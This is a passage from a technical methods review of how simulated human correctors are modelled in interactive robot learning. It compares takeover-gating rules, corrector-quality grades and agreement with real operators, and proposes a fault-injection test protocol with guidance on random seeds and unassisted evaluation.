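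Value-gap gating also makes the timing of takeovers depend on the corrector's skill. A weak corrector's action is rarely better than the robot's by the required margin, so using a worse corrector changes when takeovers happen as well as the actions taken during them.

*Gating by stalled progress* looks at the last $k$ steps instead of the next action. Teegavarapu and colleagues use

$$P(\text{takeover}\,|\,s_{t-k},\dots,s_t)=\begin{cases}p_1 & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta,\\ p_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

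The search covered windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5. The pair with the best F1 score, which balances precision against recall, was a window of $k=9$ steps and a threshold of $\delta=-0.158$. This setting was used for all tasks and participants.

The paper lists takeover probabilities of $p_1=0.599$ for steps that the rule flags and $p_0=0.377$ for the rest, both derived from observed intervention rates. But the precision and recall on held-out data imply takeovers on about 17.5% of flagged steps and 5% of the rest. If the program applied 0.377 at every unflagged step, the robot would complete fewer than two steps on average before the simulated human took over, whereas people controlled about a fifth of all steps in the original study. The code may apply the probabilities less often. Anyone reimplementing the rule should adjust them until the human's share of control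 looks realistic.

### One attempt, three different takeovers

Suppose a robot starts 40 steps from seating a peg. It approaches steadily until step 10, when it jerks its hand away and wastes five steps. It then recovers, but lands the peg on the rim at step 25 and keeps pressing. The discount is 0.99, so the reference value is $0.99^n$ when $n$ steps remain. The corrector's action is always the best one.

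The table shows each rule applied separately to this attempt, ignoring the small chance of a needless takeover. The random rule draws step 6. The progress rule uses nine steps and a mild threshold of 0.01, so it fires when the robot has made almost no progress.

| Step | What the robot is doing | Steps left | $V^*$ | Random | Value gap | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | approaching well | 34 | 0.71 | takes over | | |
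| 10 | about to jerk away | 30 | 0.74 | | takes over | |
| 25 | landing on the rim | 20 | 0.82 | | | |
| 33 | still pressing | 20 | 0.82 | | | takes over |

The value-gap rule never triggers during the jam, because each press wastes only one step. The progress rule isn't triggered by the jerk, because the robot still makes four steps of progress over the nine steps that contain it. The operator from the earlier peg example, who waits a second to see whether the peg will slip in, would take over at about step 35.

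With the fitted threshold of −0.158, the progress rule would not react to this attempt, because it reacts only when the value falls and an idealised $V^*$ stays flat while the robot presses. A critic learned from data may give a jammed peg a lower value than $V^*$ does, but it is worth replaying a few known jams to check.

These differences affect learning. The value-gap rule stops the jerk before it happens, which a person could do only by seeing the robot's next action. HG-DAgger then gets a correction in an ordinary state close to the good path, and RLIF gets its penalty within a step of the mistake. Under the progress rule, the correction starts from a jam and the penalty comes eight steps after the landing.

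### How long a takeover lasts

Teegavarapu and colleagues sample takeover lengths from the shortest 75% of those they observed in people. The program hands back control when the time is up, whether or not the problem is solved.

In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), scripted "takeover users" keep control until the attempt ends. This guarantees a finished demonstration, but a reinforcement learner then receives many long corrections that complete the task, which can inflate its critic's value estimates. The robot also never practises continuing the task after a correction.

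### Making the corrections worse

A simulated corrector can follow a weaker policy, such as the partly trained one that Teegavarapu and colleagues use. Luo and colleagues vary the quality of their correctors by training them on datasets of different sizes. In both cases, the program can still use a good reference critic to decide when to intervene, which separates the effect of poor actions from that of poor timing. But half-trained networks probably fail differently from people. They may freeze or miss a grasp, while a person using a 3D mouse overshoots and comes back.

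Added noise gives finer control over the errors, but the result depends on how the noise is correlated over time. If each of 15 corrections in similar states has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, behaviour cloning averages most of it away, leaving about $0.3/\sqrt{15}\approx 0.08$. If the corrector misjudges depth by 0.3 throughout the takeover, the full 0.3 remains. Repeating the same error in every takeover is harder still to handle, because more data doesn't reduce it. Testing with independent noise alone therefore makes imitation look more robust than it is.

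Some correctors never take full control. Pathak and Krishna also simulate "partial users", who only nudge the robot. The robot executes and records

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,a^{\text{exp}},$$

where $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the person wants and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. At $\alpha=1$ this is an ordinary takeover. At $\alpha=0.3$, the recorded action is 70% the robot's own.

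Suppose the robot pushes the peg right by 0.5 and the operator wants to push it left by 0.5. With a strength of 0.3, the recorded action is $0.7\times0.5-0.3\times0.5=0.2$ to the right, which is still the wrong way. A policy that copies it exactly will push right by 0.2 in the next round, and the next correction will bring the action to about zero. Each round removes 30% of the remaining gap, so about a third of the original disagreement is left after three rounds. A method that treats the first recording as correct and never collects another will keep pushing right.

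Pathak and Krishna wanted to remove one person's influence from a robot that several people had corrected. They tested correction strengths from 0.1 to 1 in a simulated delivery task, and a strength of 0.3 on a simulated arm with three joints. With full takeovers (strength 1), retraining on everyone else's sessions in their original order recovered the policy the robot would have had without that person, up to training noise. With strengths from 0.2 to 0.6, it did not, because other people's nudges contained the robot's own action, which still carried the removed person's habits. Nudging can therefore spread one poor corrector's errors into her colleagues' data.

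### Four grades of corrector

The tier test of Teegavarapu and colleagues varied only the policy that supplied the corrections. They sorted saved policies into four grades by success rate:

| Grade | Lift a cube | Put a can in its place | Put a square nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

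With perfect correctors, most methods reached a high success rate quickly, and imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL lost some performance, but less than the other methods. It stayed ahead with or without its imitation term, and its lead was largest with the weakest correctors.

The methods hardly differ when correctors are near-perfect, so a comparison that uses only such correctors is a weak test of robustness. The small difference also suggests that a trainer with excellent operators has little to gain from the more complicated algorithms.

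The grades are only loosely comparable across tasks. A medium-grade corrector on the can task is better than a high-grade one on the cube task, and the published results average over the three tasks. Even the lowest-grade corrector succeeds in at least 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for the pen-turning corrector in the RLIF paper. The test varies only the corrector's skill, so it doesn't cover late or careless takeovers.

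### Does the simulation agree with people?

The most useful part of the Q-OIL paper for other researchers is its check of simulated correctors against real ones. In the 48 runs described earlier, four people supervised six methods on two tasks. The methods were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, BC+RL, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked them by final success rate, then repeated the experiment with three simulated correctors using random, value-gap and progress gating. All three took their corrections from the same kind of imperfect policy, so they differed only in when they intervened.

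They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n=6$. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, with $\rho=1$. The other models reordered the baselines. HIL-SERL did better under random gating and worse under value-gap gating, which favoured HG-DAgger.

A random ordering of six methods has a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure luck. But Q-OIL, its variant without imitation and BC+RL are versions of one algorithm, so the six methods are not independent tests. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so their order at the bottom is nearly arbitrary. Swapping two adjacent methods would lower $\rho$ to 0.94, a difference that eight human runs per method can't reliably establish.

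Teegavarapu and colleagues designed both the winning algorithm, Q-OIL, and the simulated corrector, and drew on the same human data for both. The simulation might therefore favour Q-OIL for reasons that have nothing to do with real people. Q-OIL also came first in the runs with real people, which is some evidence against such a bias, but nobody outside the team has yet repeated those runs.

The model is much worse at predicting individual takeovers (its precision was only 0.175) than at ranking methods. The ranking may still hold, because learning may depend mainly on whether corrections tend to follow setbacks, how long they last and how good they are, and a model can get those right on average while missing the exact moments of takeover. These timing errors should matter most for methods that learn from the exact moment, such as RLIF and MILE.

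The check therefore supports choosing progress gating over the other two rules for short simulated arm tasks. It gives little reason to trust the size of any gap between methods, or a ranking of methods unlike the six that Teegavarapu and colleagues tried.

### Comparisons that now look doubtful

RLIF's large lead over HG-DAgger is the clearest case of a result that may depend on the simulated corrector. Luo and colleagues obtained it with value-gap gating, which places the penalty almost exactly on the mistake. In the Q-OIL study, which used real people, RLIF learned neither task, while HG-DAgger made some progress. The much smaller training budget may partly explain that reversal, but it is still unclear whether RLIF would beat HG-DAgger with a person who reacts late.

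MILE's simulated results have a more direct problem, because the simulated expert follows MILE's own formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık also trained a copy of the starting policy on 100 recorded attempts to represent what the expert expects the robot to do, and tuned the effort term to keep human control below 30% of steps. MILE's test with a real person also supports its lead over the imitation methods, but not its lead over RLIF.

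The same doubt applies to the humanoid experiments in Learning from Delayed Interventions, where the simulated corrector follows the accumulated-error rule that Zhu and colleagues build into the method. Their driving experiments avoid this problem by using human supervisors. RIFT's advantage over RLIF is also uncertain for real operators, because Pronovost and colleagues' simulated supervisor reacts to the quality of single actions.

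None of this shows that the published rankings are wrong, but a method that performs best with the simulated corrector its designers chose should also perform best with at least one they did not choose.

### A test protocol

The first step is to calibrate the simulated corrector on 20 or 30 real takeovers, if any are available, matching the distribution of takeover lengths and the share of steps under human control. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple check on timing. Its robot asks for help and learns from the expert's first few actions whether it asked at the right time. A takeover was probably late if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and probably early if her actions match what the policy would have done anyway. The simulated corrector should make about as many late and early takeovers as the real one.

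The tests should use progress gating by default, repeat the main comparison with value-gap gating, and include random gating as a control. In every run, the corrector should judge progress with a good reference critic, so that each fault below changes only one thing.

| Fault | How to inject it | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Poor actions | take corrections from a weaker saved policy | 80%, 60%, 40% and 10% success |
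| Consistent bias | add one fixed offset for the whole run | 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Late takeovers | wait after the gating rule fires | 5, 10 and 20 steps at ten steps a second |
| Missed takeovers | ignore the rule for a share of the failures | 10% and 60% |
| Needless takeovers | interrupt a share of the attempts that are going well | 10% and 50% |
| Partial control | blend the corrector's action with the robot's | strengths 0.3 and 0.6 |
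| Different strategy | take corrections from a policy trained on another route | half of takeovers and all of them |

The lower levels for missed and needless takeovers are close to the worst error rates that Wang, Wang and colleagues measured in people. The higher level for missed takeovers matches Pathak and Krishna's least attentive scripted users, who notice 40% of violations. A fixed wait is the simplest way to simulate lateness, but the accumulated-error rule is more realistic because it lets small errors pass and reacts at once to a critical one. After testing each fault alone, it helps to combine a 60% corrector with a delay of ten steps and 10% needless takeovers, since real operators rarely have only one fault.

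Compare the new method with at least these baselines:

- behaviour cloning on the initial demonstrations, to see whether the corrections help at all;
- HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and BC+RL;
- the corrector's own success rate, to see whether the robot surpasses its teacher.

Every method should start from the same policy and demonstrations, and have the same number of robot steps. The number of human steps will differ, so the evaluation should plot success against both robot and human steps. Matching only the human steps, as Korkmaz and Bıyık did, can leave a reinforcement learner with very little practice. *TimelyDAgger* also holds the number of expert actions equal when it compares takeover times, because early takeovers use the expert's effort on steps that the robot already does well.

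Three random seeds are too few for most comparisons, though both Teegavarapu and colleagues and Korkmaz and Bıyık use three in simulation. A seed fixes the random numbers in one training run. If final success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison with three seeds per method can reliably detect (with 80% power) only differences of about 34 points or more. Ten seeds lower this to about 19 points and twenty to about 13. Some methods vary far more, such as RLIF, whose walker score had a standard deviation of 50 points in one of Luo and colleagues' conditions.

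Pairing runs by seed makes comparisons between methods more precise for the same number of runs. Pathak and Krishna test every method on the same 20 seeds and compare the results seed by seed, which matters because their starting policies succeeded in anywhere from 52% to 100% of attempts. They also repeat an identical experiment with new training seeds to measure how much equivalent policies differ. Any smaller difference between methods could be noise. Ten paired seeds are a reasonable minimum for screening the faults, with twenty for the few comparisons that decide which method to use. With ten seeds, the table's 17 fault levels plus a clean condition take 180 runs per method on each task.

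Evaluations should measure success with the corrector switched off, because a success rate from training combines the robot's skill with the corrector's. Suppose one policy succeeds alone in 50% of attempts and a good corrector rescues 60% of its failures, so the logged success rate is 80%. A better policy that succeeds alone in 65% of attempts, with a weak corrector that rescues only 30% of its failures, has a logged rate of about 76%, so the log would rank the worse policy higher.

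An evaluator can freeze the policy after a fixed number of training steps and run 100 unassisted attempts from starting positions that no method saw in training. An attempt that runs out of time should count as a failure, so that a policy gets no credit for hovering over the hole. The reported results should come from the final policy instead of the best one saved during training, because choosing the best requires test results that a trainer won't have on a real robot. Two or three people can then supervise the two leading methods on the real arm, where success should be measured in the same way.
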